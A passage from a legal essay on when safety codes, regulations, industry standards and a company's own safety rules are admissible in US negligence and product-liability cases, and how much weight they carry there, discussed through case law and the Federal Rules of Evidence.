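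In *Taft v. Doane Derricks and American Family Mutual Insurance Company*, Hoover (2000) ordered a new trial on liability. Wisconsin courts apply negligence per se only if the legislature has in some way expressed an intent for the statute to support civil liability, and he read section 653(b)(4) as expressing the opposite intent. The instruction on the general duty clause had also changed what the jury had to decide. Under the common law, Derricks could argue that nobody would have foreseen the accident and could show what other farmers did. The clause would have ruled out that argument and perhaps made the evidence about other farmers irrelevant.

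Another defect was that the instruction let jurors treat a warning as proof that the hazard was recognised, and then required them to find negligence if the hazard remained. A farmer who told his workers to keep away from the chute would have been worse off than one who said nothing. Congress had also repeatedly barred OSHA from spending money to enforce its rules on farms with ten or fewer employees and no temporary labour camp, so the judge had held Derricks to a duty that OSHA could not enforce against him.

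Hoover's objections do not rule out every use of the clause. A jury deciding what a reasonable farmer would do may still find it useful to know that a hazard was widely recognised, and a consensus code on guarding floor openings could help prove that. The code would be evidence about the danger, and the broad duty to remove hazards would not become the test of negligence.

### California's change of course

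California courts have admitted the state's workplace-safety rules in negligence suits against third parties, then excluded them, then admitted them again. According to FindLaw's *Increased Liability To Third Parties From Cal-OSHA Violations*, courts routinely admitted the rules until 1971 and treated a breach as negligence per se. The legislature then enacted Labor Code section 6304.5, which allowed the rules as evidence only in proceedings between an employee and his own employer. For nearly thirty years, courts held that this barred them from suits against anyone else, although breaches of other safety laws still created a presumption of negligence under Evidence Code section 669.

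The legislature amended section 6304.5 in 1999, and the California Supreme Court interpreted the change in *Elsner v. Uveges* (2004). Elsner, who worked for a roofing contractor, injured his ankle when a scaffold collapsed under him. A carpenter employed by Uveges, the general contractor, had built the scaffold. Uveges objected to any use of the state's safety rules at trial. The court held that plaintiffs could now use the rules like any other statute or regulation, to establish the standard of care and to raise a presumption of negligence against a company other than their employer.

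California could make this choice without settling the dispute between Bownes and Cowen. Section 653(b)(4) limits the effect of the federal Act, whereas California's legislature was deciding how courts should use the state's own rules. California enforces those rules under a federally approved plan, which Delaware had lacked.

Even after the amendment, a jury in a suit against a third party may not hear whether state inspectors issued a citation after the accident, according to FindLaw. This limit helps both sides. Jurors might defer to a citation instead of deciding for themselves whether the defendant broke the rule, or they might take the lack of one to mean the site was safe when no inspector had looked closely at it.

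## The Federal Rules of Evidence and expert testimony since 1975

In federal court, the Federal Rules of Evidence usually determine whether a jury hears about a safety rule, even when the injured person is suing under state law. State law determines what the jury may conclude from a breach of that rule. Congress enacted the Federal Rules in 1975, and many states have modelled their own rules on them. Under the Federal Rules, courts admit many safety codes that they used to exclude, but usually only with the help of an expert witness.

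### A death at a cotton compress

In March 1974, a "pinch point" on a cotton compress caught Jack Johnson's head and fatally injured him. He was 20 and had worked for three months on the compress, a machine that squeezes a bale by raising a platform against a fixed plate. He stood between two large metal arms and tucked in the bagging at one end of the bale. As the arms moved, each passed within a few inches of the fixed part of the press, creating two pinch points, neither of which had a guard. Long Reach Manufacturing had just installed an unloading device that was not yet working but had brought the pinch points closer to where Johnson stood.

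His mother sued Long Reach in a federal court in Mississippi. Her lawyer offered statements from four publications: a Labor Department bulletin on machine guarding, an insurers' handbook of safety standards, and two American Standards Association codes, one of them for power presses. The trial judge excluded all four because of a 1969 Mississippi decision that allowed a government safety code into evidence only if the legislature had made the code compulsory, and a treatise only if it dealt with an exact science. The jury found for Long Reach.

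Rubin (1979), in *Johnson v. William C. Ellis & Sons Iron Works, Inc.*, ordered a new trial of the claim against Long Reach. He held that the federal rules governed, so the Mississippi decision was irrelevant. His court, the Fifth Circuit, had upheld the exclusion of the electrical table in *Whitescarver*. On rehearing, Rubin (1980) kept the result but replaced his reasoning about the publications, so the holding is in the second opinion.

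Rubin considered two exceptions to the hearsay rule. The catch-all exception, now Rule 807, admits a trustworthy statement that no other exception covers, if it proves an important fact better than any other evidence the party could reasonably obtain. Rubin said that codes from organisations formed mainly to promote safety met this test, for much the same reasons Rosellini had given in the stepladder case. But a party who relies on this exception must notify the other side in advance, and Johnson's lawyer had not.

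The learned-treatise exception, Rule 803(18), has no such requirement. Long Reach conceded that an expert had established one of the codes as a reliable authority, and Rubin thought at least two of the other publications also qualified. The plaintiff could therefore have statements from these publications read to the jury but could not introduce the documents as exhibits.

Long Reach argued that the jury had missed very little. The plaintiff's experts had said the codes supported their opinions, and one witness had read out a code's definition of a pinch point. Rubin answered that quoting several sources directly "would have been more dramatic and might have been more persuasive". The trial judge had also told the jurors that Johnson himself was negligent, which may have made them less willing to blame Long Reach.

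### What the treatise exception requires

In the U.S. Code (2013), Rule 803(18) covers statements in "a treatise, periodical, or pamphlet". A booklet of standards is a pamphlet in the ordinary sense, and at least one court has read the list generously. The Federal Judicial Center's *Case Law Divergence from the Federal Rules of Evidence* describes a decision from 2000 that admitted an authoritative videotape because the judges found it "overly artificial" to trust information in print but not on tape. Safety engineering should satisfy both the current rule and an older version, printed in the U.S. Code's *28 USC Appendix Rule 803*, that required a subject of "history, medicine, or other science or art". The current text omits those words, but the committee that reworded the evidence rules in 2011 said it meant only to improve their style.

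Someone must establish the publication as a reliable authority. The party's own expert can do this, the opposing expert can admit it, or the judge can take judicial notice of it, which means accepting it as beyond reasonable dispute without proof. *§ 33.16 Learned Treatises*, part of a book on evidence law, gives *Gray's Anatomy* as an example. Because any one of these methods is enough, an opposing expert cannot keep out a standard work simply by refusing to call it authoritative.

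A dispute over a safety code's authority may become a dispute over the committee that wrote it. Hurwitz and Lu report that in 2022 a federal judge in Georgia cited the drafting process of ISO, an international standards body, as a reason to trust its standards. In a 2003 Wisconsin case, by contrast, there was evidence that an ANSI committee might not have represented a broad cross-section of interests. Judge Hale's complaint that manufacturers had influenced the stepladder code is therefore still relevant.

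The advisory committee that drafted Rule 803(18) considered treatises trustworthy because their writers write primarily and impartially for other professionals, who can expose mistakes, and have their reputations at stake. These reasons only partly apply to codes. A manufacturer on a standards committee is not impartial, and no single author's reputation is at stake. However, ANSI requires a standards developer to answer reasoned objections before it approves a standard, a requirement few treatise writers face.

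The committee was more concerned that jurors would misunderstand a treatise than that its author would mislead them. Appeals courts had already refused to uphold findings about disability that relied on medical texts without an expert's help. Rule 803(18) therefore requires an expert on the stand who can explain the passage. The expert must have relied on it in his own testimony or been asked about it on cross-examination. The ban on exhibits has the same purpose. Jurors who had the whole booklet during deliberations could apply a rule for a different kind of machine, with no expert there to correct them. In *McComish*, Francis had let the trial judge decide whether jurors received a code or only heard it read, but under the federal rule they may only hear it read when it comes in as a treatise.

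Some states have kept the older, narrower rule, under which a treatise can be used only to challenge an expert's testimony. *§ 33.16 Learned Treatises* cites a Michigan rule that admitted treatises "for impeachment purposes only". New York has no general exception for learned treatises either. A lawyer there may confront an expert with a work that the expert accepts as authoritative, but may not offer it as proof of what it says. Sawyer's ANSI booklet was admissible in New York for a different reason, as possible evidence of the industry's general custom. A New York lawyer who described the same booklet as a treatise might fail to get it admitted.

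### A motel fire in Delaware

A code can influence a jury even if the judge excludes it. In April 1969 a guest at the Delmar Motel dropped a cigarette in his room and escaped from the fire without raising the alarm. Yameen Hassan, a guest on the floor above, died of his burns six days later. In 1965 Delaware had adopted the NFPA's Life Safety Code, which required fire doors on stairways and, in many motels, an alarm system. But the Delmar was about thirty years older than these regulations, which covered an existing building only if the state's fire commission had found it hazardous. The commission had never inspected the Delmar. The trial judge excluded the regulations, and the jury found that the owners had not been negligent.

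In *Hassan v. Stafford*, Rosenn (1973) upheld the verdict. The lawyer for Hassan's estate had accepted the ruling at trial, and Rosenn thought it had done no harm. A deputy fire marshal named Lynch had told the jury that current standards called for fire doors and an internal alarm, and that the motel had neither. On cross-examination he named the NFPA code as one basis for his opinion. Rosenn considered this testimony at least as effective as "merely reading the cold regulations".

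Rubin took nearly the opposite view of how jurors respond to direct quotation. Neither judge cited evidence about jurors, and differences between the two trials may explain much of their disagreement. A fire official told Hassan's jury the substance of the missing requirements. Johnson's jury heard much less of the codes, and the trial judge told them that the victim was at fault.

*Hassan* is weak authority for excluding a code today. Rosenn applied a pre-1975 rule of procedure that required him to look partly to Delaware's evidence law. He also acknowledged that courts were increasingly admitting regulations as evidence of the standard of care, even when the regulations did not bind the defendant, and he left open whether his own court should do the same.

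### Other routes to the jury

Lynch's testimony is an early example of what Rule 703 now allows. An expert may base an opinion on inadmissible material if experts in the field ordinarily rely on such material, as safety engineers do on codes. Since 2000, however, the rule has let the side that called the expert disclose that material to the jury only if its value in helping jurors assess the opinion substantially outweighs its prejudicial effect. Rule 803(18) is more useful to a lawyer who can meet its conditions, because the code passage itself then becomes evidence.

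A lawyer who offers a code only to prove notice does not need a hearsay exception. Hurwitz and Lu cite a 2020 federal appeal in which OSHA's reports on earlier accidents were relevant to notice and foreseeability. A lawyer who offers a code to prove feasibility may need an exception. If a committee published a drawing of a guard before the defendant built its machine, the drawing shows that somebody had already thought of the design. But a lawyer who wants the jury to believe the committee's statement that the guard works at full speed is offering the statement for its truth and needs an exception.

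Rule 803(8), the exception for public records, covers a public office's records of its own activities and of matters it had a duty to observe and report. In civil cases it also covers factual findings from a legally authorised investigation. A judge can exclude any of these records if the circumstances suggest they are untrustworthy. A private committee's code is not a public record. The Labor Department bulletin in Johnson's case came from a public office, but its general advice about guards is not obviously a factual finding from an investigation.

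An official accident report fits this exception better. Before 1975, one appeals court admitted a Bureau of Mines report on the cause of a gas-tank explosion, while another excluded a state fire marshal's report on a gas explosion. The advisory committee favored admitting such reports unless there was reason to distrust them. It suggested that judges consider how prompt the investigation was, how skilled the investigator was, whether there was a hearing, and whether anyone had a motive to distort the findings.

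Rule 803(17) admits market quotations, lists, directories and other compilations that the public or people in a particular occupation generally rely on. *§ 33.15 Market Reports; Commercial Lists* includes telephone directories and mortality tables, and cites a 2003 appeal that approved the use of an insurance-crime database. Lawyers might prefer this exception for codes because, unlike Rule 803(18), it requires no expert and does not ban exhibits. But Babcock (2016) warned that courts generally apply it strictly. A code's table of cable strengths resembles the reference data that the rule covers, but an instruction to guard a press is advice. If judges admitted whole codes as compilations, parties could easily avoid the safeguards in Rule 803(18).

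### Relevance

A code that satisfies a hearsay exception must still be relevant, which depends partly on its date. A standard published after an accident cannot show what the defendant should have followed beforehand, although it may help prove that a safer design was feasible. Hurwitz and Lu describe a 2022 case against a Michigan power company in which the experts analysed later editions of the National Electrical Safety Code. The judge thought it odd that nobody had offered evidence about whether the installation, when new, complied with the code.

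Courts also consider whom a code addresses. OSHA's rules bind employers, so manufacturers often object when an injured worker's expert relies on them. In 2005 a federal judge in Wisconsin found OSHA's rules irrelevant and misleading in a suit against a manufacturer. In 2015 a judge in New York barred an expert from relying on OSHA's machine-guarding rules because there was no evidence that manufacturers treated them as their own standard, but let the same expert rely on standards from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). Connecticut's highest court, by contrast, held in 1997 that evidence of OSHA compliance could help show whether a product was as safe as consumers expected.

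These decisions are easier to reconcile if the judge looks at what the rule describes. An OSHA rule that specifies a guard gives some information about what makes a machine safe, whoever has to install the guard, but a rule about training operators gives little information about the machine's design. Hurwitz and Lu report that a Maine court found such a rule poorly suited even to proving that an operator had been careless, because the rule applied to his employer.

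### Unfair prejudice

Rule 403 lets a judge exclude a relevant code if jurors are too likely to mistake it for law. An Ohio court excluded an ASME standard on using hammers, which the manufacturer had offered to show that the user's conduct was unforeseeable, because it thought jurors might believe that the standard governed the user. In a 2025 suit over a crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, the plaintiffs wanted to stop Tesla from mentioning an engineering society's levels of driving automation, but a federal judge in Florida found no undue prejudice.

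Rule 403 also lets judges exclude evidence for being repetitive. In Johnson's case, Rubin upheld the exclusion of a film of the compress at work, partly because witnesses had already described the operation. The film also showed guards that had not been on the press when Johnson was injured. A judge could similarly stop a lawyer from reading the same requirement from six codes, although Rubin's remark about the persuasive force of several sources supports allowing more than one.

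### Testing the expert's method

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), the Supreme Court told trial judges to check that a scientific expert's methods were reliable before letting the jury hear the testimony. It extended this duty to engineers and other technical experts in 1999. Rule 702 now requires the party calling an expert to show that the expert's knowledge will help the jury, that the testimony is based on enough facts, that the methods are reliable, and that the opinion reflects "a reliable application" of those methods to the case (Trial Magazine, 2025).

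Since December 2023, Rule 702 has also said that the party calling an expert must show that each condition for admitting the testimony is "more likely than not" satisfied. Cruz (2023), in *Federal Rule of Evidence 702*, notes that this party had always had the burden. The ABA Construction Forum (2023) explains that the amendment was meant to correct the many courts that had left doubts about an expert's factual basis and use of a method to the jury, as questions of weight. The Federalist Society's *A Brief Guide to the 2023 Amendments to the Federal Rules* quotes one explanation for the mistake: Rule 104(a), under which judges decide whether evidence is admissible, does not mention the standard of proof, and *Daubert* mentions it only in a footnote.

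An expert therefore has to do more than cite a code. Hurwitz and Lu describe a New Jersey case from 2001 in which the judge excluded an expert who had listed the applicable standards in his report but never applied them. In a 2015 Virginia case, the judge was not convinced that ANSI had adopted the "design safety hierarchy" that an expert attributed to it.

Some judges have admitted experts who cited no standard, and treated the omission as a question of weight. That can still be right under the amended rule, because an engineer may have tested the machine or used another sound method. In a case about the cause of a fire, for example, a judge accepted that departing from NFPA 921, a widely used guide to fire investigation, did not automatically make an investigator unreliable. But decisions from before the amendment need careful reading, because treating a missing standard as a question of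 weight is no longer enough if the judge never asked whether the expert's own method was reliable.

Even a reliable expert should not tell the jury what the law requires. Rule 704 allows an opinion on an issue that the jury must decide, but courts generally exclude opinions that merely state a legal conclusion. An engineer can say that a press has no guard, that an ANSI standard calls for one, and that competent designers follow the standard. If he adds that the manufacturer was "negligent", he tells the jurors what verdict to reach without giving them more engineering knowledge. Lynch's opinion that the motel did not comply with "current standards of recognized fire protection" was less open to this objection, because it compared the building with fire-safety practice and did not say whether the motel was negligent.

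### Hurwitz and Lu's survey of 107 cases

Many of these rulings come from Hurwitz and Lu's 2026 survey of technology tort cases. They searched Westlaw, a legal database, for terms such as "industry standard" near "liability", and for the names of standards bodies alongside phrases about safer designs. They read the results and kept 107 cases that discussed standards in a relevant way. They summarised each case, wrote memos on the main issues and prepared detailed outlines.

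ChatGPT 5.2 Pro received all of this material, looked for further patterns, and wrote the first draft of the survey and of the section on AI. The draft was then revised. Hurwitz and Lu disclose some of their prompts. In one, they asked ChatGPT whether it was making anything up. In another, they told it that at least one citation was wrong and asked it to find an example.

They conclude that compliance with a standard is almost never conclusive and that non-compliance is rarely enough by itself. How much a standard counts depends on the purpose for which a party offers it, on how well it fits the defendant and the danger in the case, on whether it matches what people knew at the time, and on whether a reliable expert presents it. They were most surprised that courts so often treat standards as a problem of evidence. Disputes tend to arise in challenges to experts, requests to exclude evidence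 and arguments over jury instructions, and less often concern whether a standard defines the defendant's duty.

Hurwitz and Lu acknowledge that the sample is not comprehensive and is too small for econometric analysis. It also mixes states and legal doctrines, so they offer it as a guide to recurring questions. The search method may partly explain their most surprising finding. Judges often write opinions when lawyers dispute evidence, but Westlaw may not show when both sides accept a code without argument or when a case settles because of one.

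The published article still contains inconsistencies. It gives two volume numbers for the Michigan power-company case. One footnote lists two decisions as examples of standards that prove duty, while the main text says one concerned feasibility and the other what the industry knew. These mistakes don't undermine the broad conclusion, which agrees with the older decisions on custom and codes, but a lawyer should read any case in the survey before citing it.

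### The press brake in a federal court

If Philip Sawyer's case went to trial in a federal court today, his lawyer would first have to show that the ANSI booklet was relevant before using it against Dreis & Krump. If ANSI published the booklet after the company sold the press, it could help show that a guard was feasible, but not that the company had ignored an existing standard. If the booklet made the employer responsible for guarding the press, it might help Dreis & Krump more than Sawyer.

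Under Rule 403, the judge would consider whether jurors might mistake the booklet's "requirements" for law. A clear instruction would probably prevent that mistake, and Simons held that the judge at Sawyer's actual trial should have given one.

Under Rule 702, a court might admit only part of the engineer's testimony. He could explain why the press needed a guard if he showed how the booklet applied to that machine and to the way Sawyer used it. His theory of how the accident happened, which Simons treated as speculation, would be harder to admit. Under Rule 703, the engineer could rely on the booklet even if it were inadmissible, but Sawyer's lawyer could not normally read it to the jury on that basis.

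The exceptions for public records and compilations would probably not help, since a private body published the booklet and its advice on guarding is not a list or directory. Rule 803(18) would be the best exception to use. Once the engineer had testified that the booklet was a reliable authority and that he relied on its guarding passage, the lawyer could have that passage read aloud.

The booklet could also be evidence against Cambridge Filter, Sawyer's employer, which had received it before the accident. If Dreis & Krump offered it only to prove that Cambridge Filter had notice of the danger, it would not be hearsay, and the ban on exhibits in Rule 803(18) would not apply. The judge could admit the booklet and tell the jurors to use it only on the question of notice, or could exclude it under Rule 403 if they seemed unlikely to follow that instruction. The jurors at the actual trial asked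 for the booklet in the jury room. If it had been admitted only as a learned treatise, a federal judge would have had to refuse, though he could have had the passage read to them again.

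## A company's own safety rules as evidence against it

Sawyer's lawyer would have had an easier time if the guarding requirements had come from Dreis & Krump's own manual. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 801(d)(2), a party's statement is not hearsay when the other side offers it against that party. The rule also covers statements that employees make about their work while they hold the job, and statements that a company adopts as its own. A company has no need to cross-examine itself, and it can call its managers to explain what they meant. A plaintiff therefore needs no expert to vouch for a manual, and jurors may take it into the jury room. The manual must still be relevant, and a judge can exclude it under Rule 403.

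Rule 801(d)(2) allows a statement to be used only against the party that made or adopted it, so Dreis & Krump could not have used the rule to introduce its own manual. A company can also adopt parts of an outside standard. Hurwitz and Lu describe a 2013 case against a truck manufacturer in which references to OSHA and ANSI in internal documents could suggest that the company considered those standards relevant.

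Winters (1959), in *The Evidentiary Value of Defendant's Safety Rules in a Negligence Action*, found no case that discussed company rules as hearsay. He distinguished management's decision to adopt a rule from the rule's existence at the time of the accident. The decision is an admission that the company thought the precaution proper. The rule's existence is one of the circumstances in which an employee acts, because a careful employee takes his employer's safety rules into account. As one of those circumstances, the rule can also be evidence against the employee who broke it.

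A company's manual is also weaker evidence than a consensus code because one company can adopt a rule that none of its competitors thinks necessary, while a code needs the votes of a mixed committee. Breaking such a company rule may show little about what reasonable companies do.

### A streetcar company's rules

In the 1890s a man was crossing Seventh Street in St. Paul to catch an eastbound streetcar. It arrived before he could cross its track, so he turned to walk behind it, and a westbound car knocked him down. The trial judge let the jury see the company's rules for its crews, although there was no evidence that the man knew of them.

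In *Fonda v. St. Paul City Railway Co.* (1898), the Minnesota Supreme Court ordered a new trial, partly over the use of the company's own rules as evidence. Justice Mitchell, who had treated the breach of a poison-label statute as conclusive evidence of negligence, refused to treat the breach of a private rule as evidence at all. He wrote that nobody can use private rules to "fix the standard of his duty to others", since they may require more or less than the law does. He also thought it unfair to count a rule as an admission, because a business with more cautious rules would be worse off in court and would do better to write none.

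Other courts took the same view, including the Wisconsin Supreme Court in *Marolla v. American Family Mutual Insurance* (1968). An insurer wanted to use a railway's safety rule to increase the injured plaintiff's share of the blame, but the court upheld the judgment for the plaintiff. LexPlug's *Marolla v. American Family Mutual Insurance Case Brief* explains that admitting such rules would have let the standard of care vary from one defendant to another.

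A court that follows Mitchell may still admit a company's rule for a different purpose. *Your Company's Policies, Procedures and Safety Rules*, a note by the Virginia law firm KPM Law, cites a 2006 ruling that training materials could help prove gross negligence by showing that a defendant had ignored his training with complete indifference to other people's safety.

A rule can also show that a company knew about a danger. Winters describes a 1955 Arizona case in which a railway's rule required a crew member to go into an unguarded crossing before the crew sent uncoupled cars rolling over it. One of these cars hit the plaintiff's automobile. The court admitted the rule because it indicated that the railway knew, or should have known, that the practice was dangerous. A plaintiff who uses a rule this way does not have to prove that anyone broke it. The rule may also show that a precaution is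 feasible, since companies do not usually order employees to do the impossible.

### A chef's drive home

On March 11, 2004, John Ahern, a chef at a Massachusetts nursing home, met his supervisor at a restaurant after his shift. They discussed menus and an upcoming health inspection while he drank vodka. He then drove home drunk and hit Charles Lev, who was crossing the street. The nursing home's owner, Beverly Enterprises, had a written policy against drinking while conducting company business, and Lev argued that the supervisor should have enforced it.

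Under *Lev v. Beverly Enterprises* (2010), an employee's violation of an employer's rule meant to protect other people is evidence of negligence, for which the employer may be liable. Massachusetts courts had accepted this since at least 1904. According to *Guide to Evidence Section 414. Industry and safety standards* (2025), a company's unwritten practice is admissible too, as the state's highest court held in *Commonwealth v. Angelo Todesca Corp.*, a criminal case.

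Lev nevertheless lost. The court held that a policy cannot create a duty of care if the defendant otherwise had none. Beverly had not supplied the drinks, and an employer does not ordinarily have to stop an employee from driving home drunk after a meeting in a restaurant. The policy was also meant to protect residents, employees and visitors, not pedestrians elsewhere in the city.

A North Carolina decision reproduced on ibiblio, an online archive, had the opposite outcome. The employer also had an alcohol policy, and the court agreed that the policy alone did not make it liable. But the drinking took place on company premises, and the company allowed it and took part in it. The court held that the policy, together with the common-law duty of employers to control their employees in some circumstances, set a standard whose breach could be negligence. The two decisions are consistent if the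 duty depends on the employer's control over the drinking and the policy only helps to show what the employer should have done.

A claim can also fail because the company's rule was meant to prevent a different harm, even if the company plainly owed a duty. In a 1923 New York case, a streetcar company required its crews to shut the doors to the front platform. A boy went onto the platform, jumped off while the car was moving and was hurt. He could not rely on the rule, because the company had adopted it to keep passengers from distracting the driver.

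### A puddle at Wal-Mart

Ruth Ann Wright slipped on a puddle in the outdoor garden area of a Wal-Mart in Carmel, Indiana. Both sides agreed to put the store's manual into evidence. The manual prohibited leaving a spill unattended and required employees to use safety cones, though former managers disagreed about whether it applied outdoors. The judge told jurors that violations of the manual tended to show the care that Wal-Mart recognised as ordinary care. The jury assessed Wright's damages at $600,000, which was reduced to $420,000 because she was 30 per cent at fault.

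In *Wal-Mart Stores, Inc. v. Wright* (2002), the Indiana Supreme Court ordered a new trial because of that instruction. Justice Boehm found two mistakes in it. First, it assumed that the manual described what Wal-Mart considered ordinary care, but a store may want spills cleaned up quickly to look tidy or to protect its merchandise. Second, even if Wal-Mart did consider every step in the manual ordinary care, its opinion was irrelevant, like the haystack owner's in *Vaughan v. Menlove*. A company can hold itself to a higher standard than the law requires without taking on a greater legal duty to its customers.

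Boehm's opinion is narrower than Mitchell's. Wal-Mart did not dispute that the jury could see the manual, and Boehm said earlier Indiana cases supported admitting it. He objected to telling jurors that the manual showed what ordinary care was. Wright's lawyer had relied on that idea throughout the trial and argued at the end that the manual's rules showed "what is reasonable under the circumstances".

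An appeals decision in Indiana Courts (2010) applied Boehm's reasoning to an elementary school's response to a medical emergency. The jury instruction listed the school's alleged failures and required the plaintiff to prove only one of them. The appeals court objected that jurors could have found the school negligent just because it had not formed a first-aid team.

Boehm and the Massachusetts judges in *Lev* both treat breach of a company's rule as something less than negligence per se. The practical difference is in what the judge tells the jury. In *Steinberg v. Lomenick*, Florida's Third District Court of Appeal cites earlier rulings that internal policies are some evidence of the standard of care. Another Florida decision, which Boehm quotes, calls for expressly cautioning the jury that such policies are not a legal standard.

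In *Danbois v. New York Cent. R. Co.* (1963), the New York Court of Appeals approved a more precise jury instruction. On a stormy night, a motorist had run into the side of a freight train crossing a highway. The railway's rule 103 required a crew member to protect any unguarded crossing during switching, and nobody had done so. The trial judge told jurors that breaking the rule was not negligence in itself. They had to decide whether reasonable prudence required what the rule did, and if the rule required more than that, the motorist could not rely on it. The Court of Appeals added that a judge should perhaps exclude a rule from evidence if it clearly goes beyond reasonable care. By 1992 the court had accepted that breaking such a rule is not evidence of negligence.

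### Whether admission discourages ambitious rules

Two hypothetical supermarkets illustrate Mitchell's argument about incentives. Suppose reasonable care requires an employee to check the floor every 30 minutes. One supermarket's rules require a check every 15 minutes, and the other's every 30. In each, a customer slips 25 minutes after the last check. Both supermarkets took the same care, but only the stricter one broke its own rule. If jurors treat that breach as negligence, the stricter supermarket loses because it set a higher standard than the law required.

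Winters gave several reasons to doubt that companies would weaken their rules if courts admitted them as evidence. A company that has no rules for a dangerous activity may be negligent for that reason alone. Strict rules also prevent accidents and therefore lawsuits. Insurers have reason to press for them, and managers usually do not want to hurt people. He also thought that admitting the rules would encourage companies to enforce them.

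These are reasonable points, but Winters offered no measurements of how companies had behaved in states that admitted their rules. His reasons also concern whether a company will have a safety rule more than how its lawyers will word it. A company that fears its manual will be used against it may replace "check every 15 minutes" with "take every precaution". Courts have excluded rules that broad because they demand more than ordinary care, so the vague wording protects the company but is much less useful to the employee who has to check the floor.

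The *Danbois* instruction answers part of Mitchell's objection, since under it the stricter supermarket should win. But it works only if jurors have another way to decide that 30 minutes is enough. If the manual's number is the only one they hear, they may treat it as the standard whatever the judge says. A plaintiff who relies on a company's rule should therefore also have to show that other careful companies do something similar, unless the danger is obvious enough for jurors to judge unaided. This would reduce the risk of liability for companies that set themselves strict rules, while still letting the jury hear those rules.

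Winters opposed letting companies use their own rules to prove that they had been careful. A company that could point to its compliance would have a reason to write lax rules. In Massachusetts, by contrast, either side may offer safety rules as evidence.

### When a promise creates a duty

Although Beverly's alcohol policy did not create a duty to Lev, a company can acquire a duty by undertaking to protect someone. Under section 323 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, the American Law Institute's earlier summary, a person who performs a service, paid or unpaid, that he should recognise as necessary for someone else's safety must use reasonable care. If he does not, he is liable for physical harm when his carelessness increases the risk, or when the harm results from the other person's reliance on him.

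Section 324A extends this duty to third parties. Suppose a factory hires a firm to inspect its boilers, the firm does so carelessly, and an explosion injures a worker. The worker can sue the firm if its carelessness increased the risk, if it had taken over a duty the factory owed its workers, or if the factory or the worker relied on the inspections. Sections 42 and 43 of the Restatement (Third) contain the current versions of both rules.

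Under section 42, a risk has increased if it is greater than it would have been had nobody undertaken the service. A company that promises extra inspections and never makes them usually leaves people no worse off, unless they relied on the promise. A federal court that cited the New York Court of Appeals in *Danbois* also described a case in which rules about school crossing guards were evidence that the defendant had assumed a duty to supervise the crossings. A parent who expects a guard may stop walking a child to school, and the child is then in more danger if no guard comes.

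Reliance on an internal manual is hard to prove because injured strangers have seldom read it. Published promises, including AI developers' safety frameworks, are easier to rely on, but the plaintiff must still show that someone relied on them. The company must also have undertaken a service, and section 323 left open whether a promise is enough if the company never begins to perform it. Hurwitz and Lu cite a 2017 case involving the seed company Syngenta as an example of the argument that a company assumes a duty by adopting an industry policy. The argument is weak on its own, because adopting a policy for one's own business is not obviously a service to anyone else.

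Reliance can also help a plaintiff whose own care is in question, as Mitchell recognised in *Fonda*. Winters describes an Illinois railway that forbade its trains to pass another train while passengers were getting on or off. A mail clerk stepped out from behind a stopped train without looking, and a train passing through the station at 25 miles an hour struck him. The court thought he had probably known the rule after a year in the job and could reasonably have trusted the railway to follow it.

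A false statement about safety is a separate ground of liability. To prove fraud, a plaintiff must generally show that the company knowingly or recklessly made a false statement of an important fact, meant people to act on it, and caused harm when the plaintiff reasonably did so. Many courts also allow claims for careless false statements that lead to physical injury. A company that says it tests every brake when it tests none has made a false statement, but one that promises to test every brake and later stops has committed fraud only if it never intended to keep the promise. Hurwitz and Lu describe a 2023 ruling in which a federal judge in Maryland allowed expert opinions that a company had advertised compliance with the standards of ASTM, a private standards body, without testing for it. In such a case the plaintiff can use the standard to show that the advertising was untrue, even if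 reasonable care required less.

### Rules changed after or before an accident

Under Federal Rule of Evidence 407, a plaintiff may not use measures taken after an injury that would have made it less likely to prove negligence, a defective product or the need for a warning. If a customer slips in a shop that checks its floor every hour, and the shop then starts to require a check every 15 minutes, the customer cannot use the new rule to argue that the old one was careless. The judge may still admit the new rule for another purpose, such as contradicting a witness or, if the shop denies that more frequent checks were feasible, proving that they were. For example, if a manager testifies that nobody could check more than once an hour, the customer's lawyer will probably ask about the new rule.

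Mitchell thought that using a company's existing rules against it was just as unfair as using its later repairs. Winters explained that the two differ because a company that adopts a rule before an accident can still avoid both the accident and the lawsuit. After an accident, the company can no longer prevent that injury, and a repair may only supply evidence to the person already suing. Rule 407 makes the same distinction. A 1997 amendment made clear that it does not cover changes made before the injury, even if the company made them after selling the product.

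Suppose instead that the shop had weakened its rule before the accident, changing from checks every 15 minutes to hourly ones a month before the customer fell. Rule 407 does not exclude the old rule, because the change came before the injury and made the injury more likely. An employee who checked hourly broke no rule then in force, so the customer cannot use a breach as evidence of negligence, as a plaintiff could under *Lev*. But the old rule helps to prove that the shop knew about the danger and had once thought frequent checks practical.

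The shop's reasons for the change would then matter a good deal. Winters acknowledged that companies sometimes have to replace rules that turn out to be unworkable. If the shop's records show that the extra checks almost never found a spill, jurors may conclude that the old rule required more than reasonable care. If the only reason in the records is the cost of employees' time, the customer can argue that the shop knowingly gave up a precaution that worked.

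## When following a code protects the defendant, from product cases to safe-harbour statutes

A company that has followed a safety code usually wants the jury to know. An outside code helps its case more than its own manual does, because no manufacturer can write an ANSI standard alone. In most negligence cases, proof of compliance helps the defendant but does not settle whether it took reasonable care. Some legislatures, however, have made compliance a defence.

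### Compliance as evidence of care

New Mexico's standard jury instruction, *Ordinary care; evidence* (NMOneSource), provides that compliance with industry standards or government rules "is evidence of ordinary care, but it is not conclusive." The rest restates Holmes's rule about custom.

According to the instruction's notes, a judge should not give the instruction when the plaintiff relies only on negligence per se, because following a custom does not excuse breaking a government requirement. For example, a seller who left off a legally required guard cannot defend himself by proving that all his competitors left it off too.

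Even a government rule may not cover the danger that injured the plaintiff. *The devil is in the details* (Yoka, 2025) describes a California suit over a General Motors pickup that had no padded head restraint. The plaintiff's expert conceded that the federal standard on head restraints did not apply to that truck, and the trial judge ended the case. The appeals court reversed, holding that compliance with the federal standards did not rule out a defect. Regulators may leave a vehicle out of a rule because they think it is safe or because they have not dealt with it yet.

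Compliance with a government rule sometimes wins a case outright. In *Ramirez v. Plough, Inc.* (1993), California's highest court held that the maker of a nonprescription drug did not have to print warnings in any language but English, because state and federal law required only English. Yoka explains that a court may accept the legal minimum as sufficient when the case presents only the ordinary situation the rule was meant for. That approach suits the choice of languages for a drug label, because a jury would see the needs of one family, while a regulator has to consider every language its public reads and the space on the box.

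Federal law can also displace state negligence law. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the United States Supreme Court barred a suit over a 1987 car that had no driver's airbag, because federal regulators had deliberately let manufacturers choose among several kinds of restraint. A verdict that the car needed an airbag would have removed that choice. A private code cannot have this effect unless the federal government adopts it.

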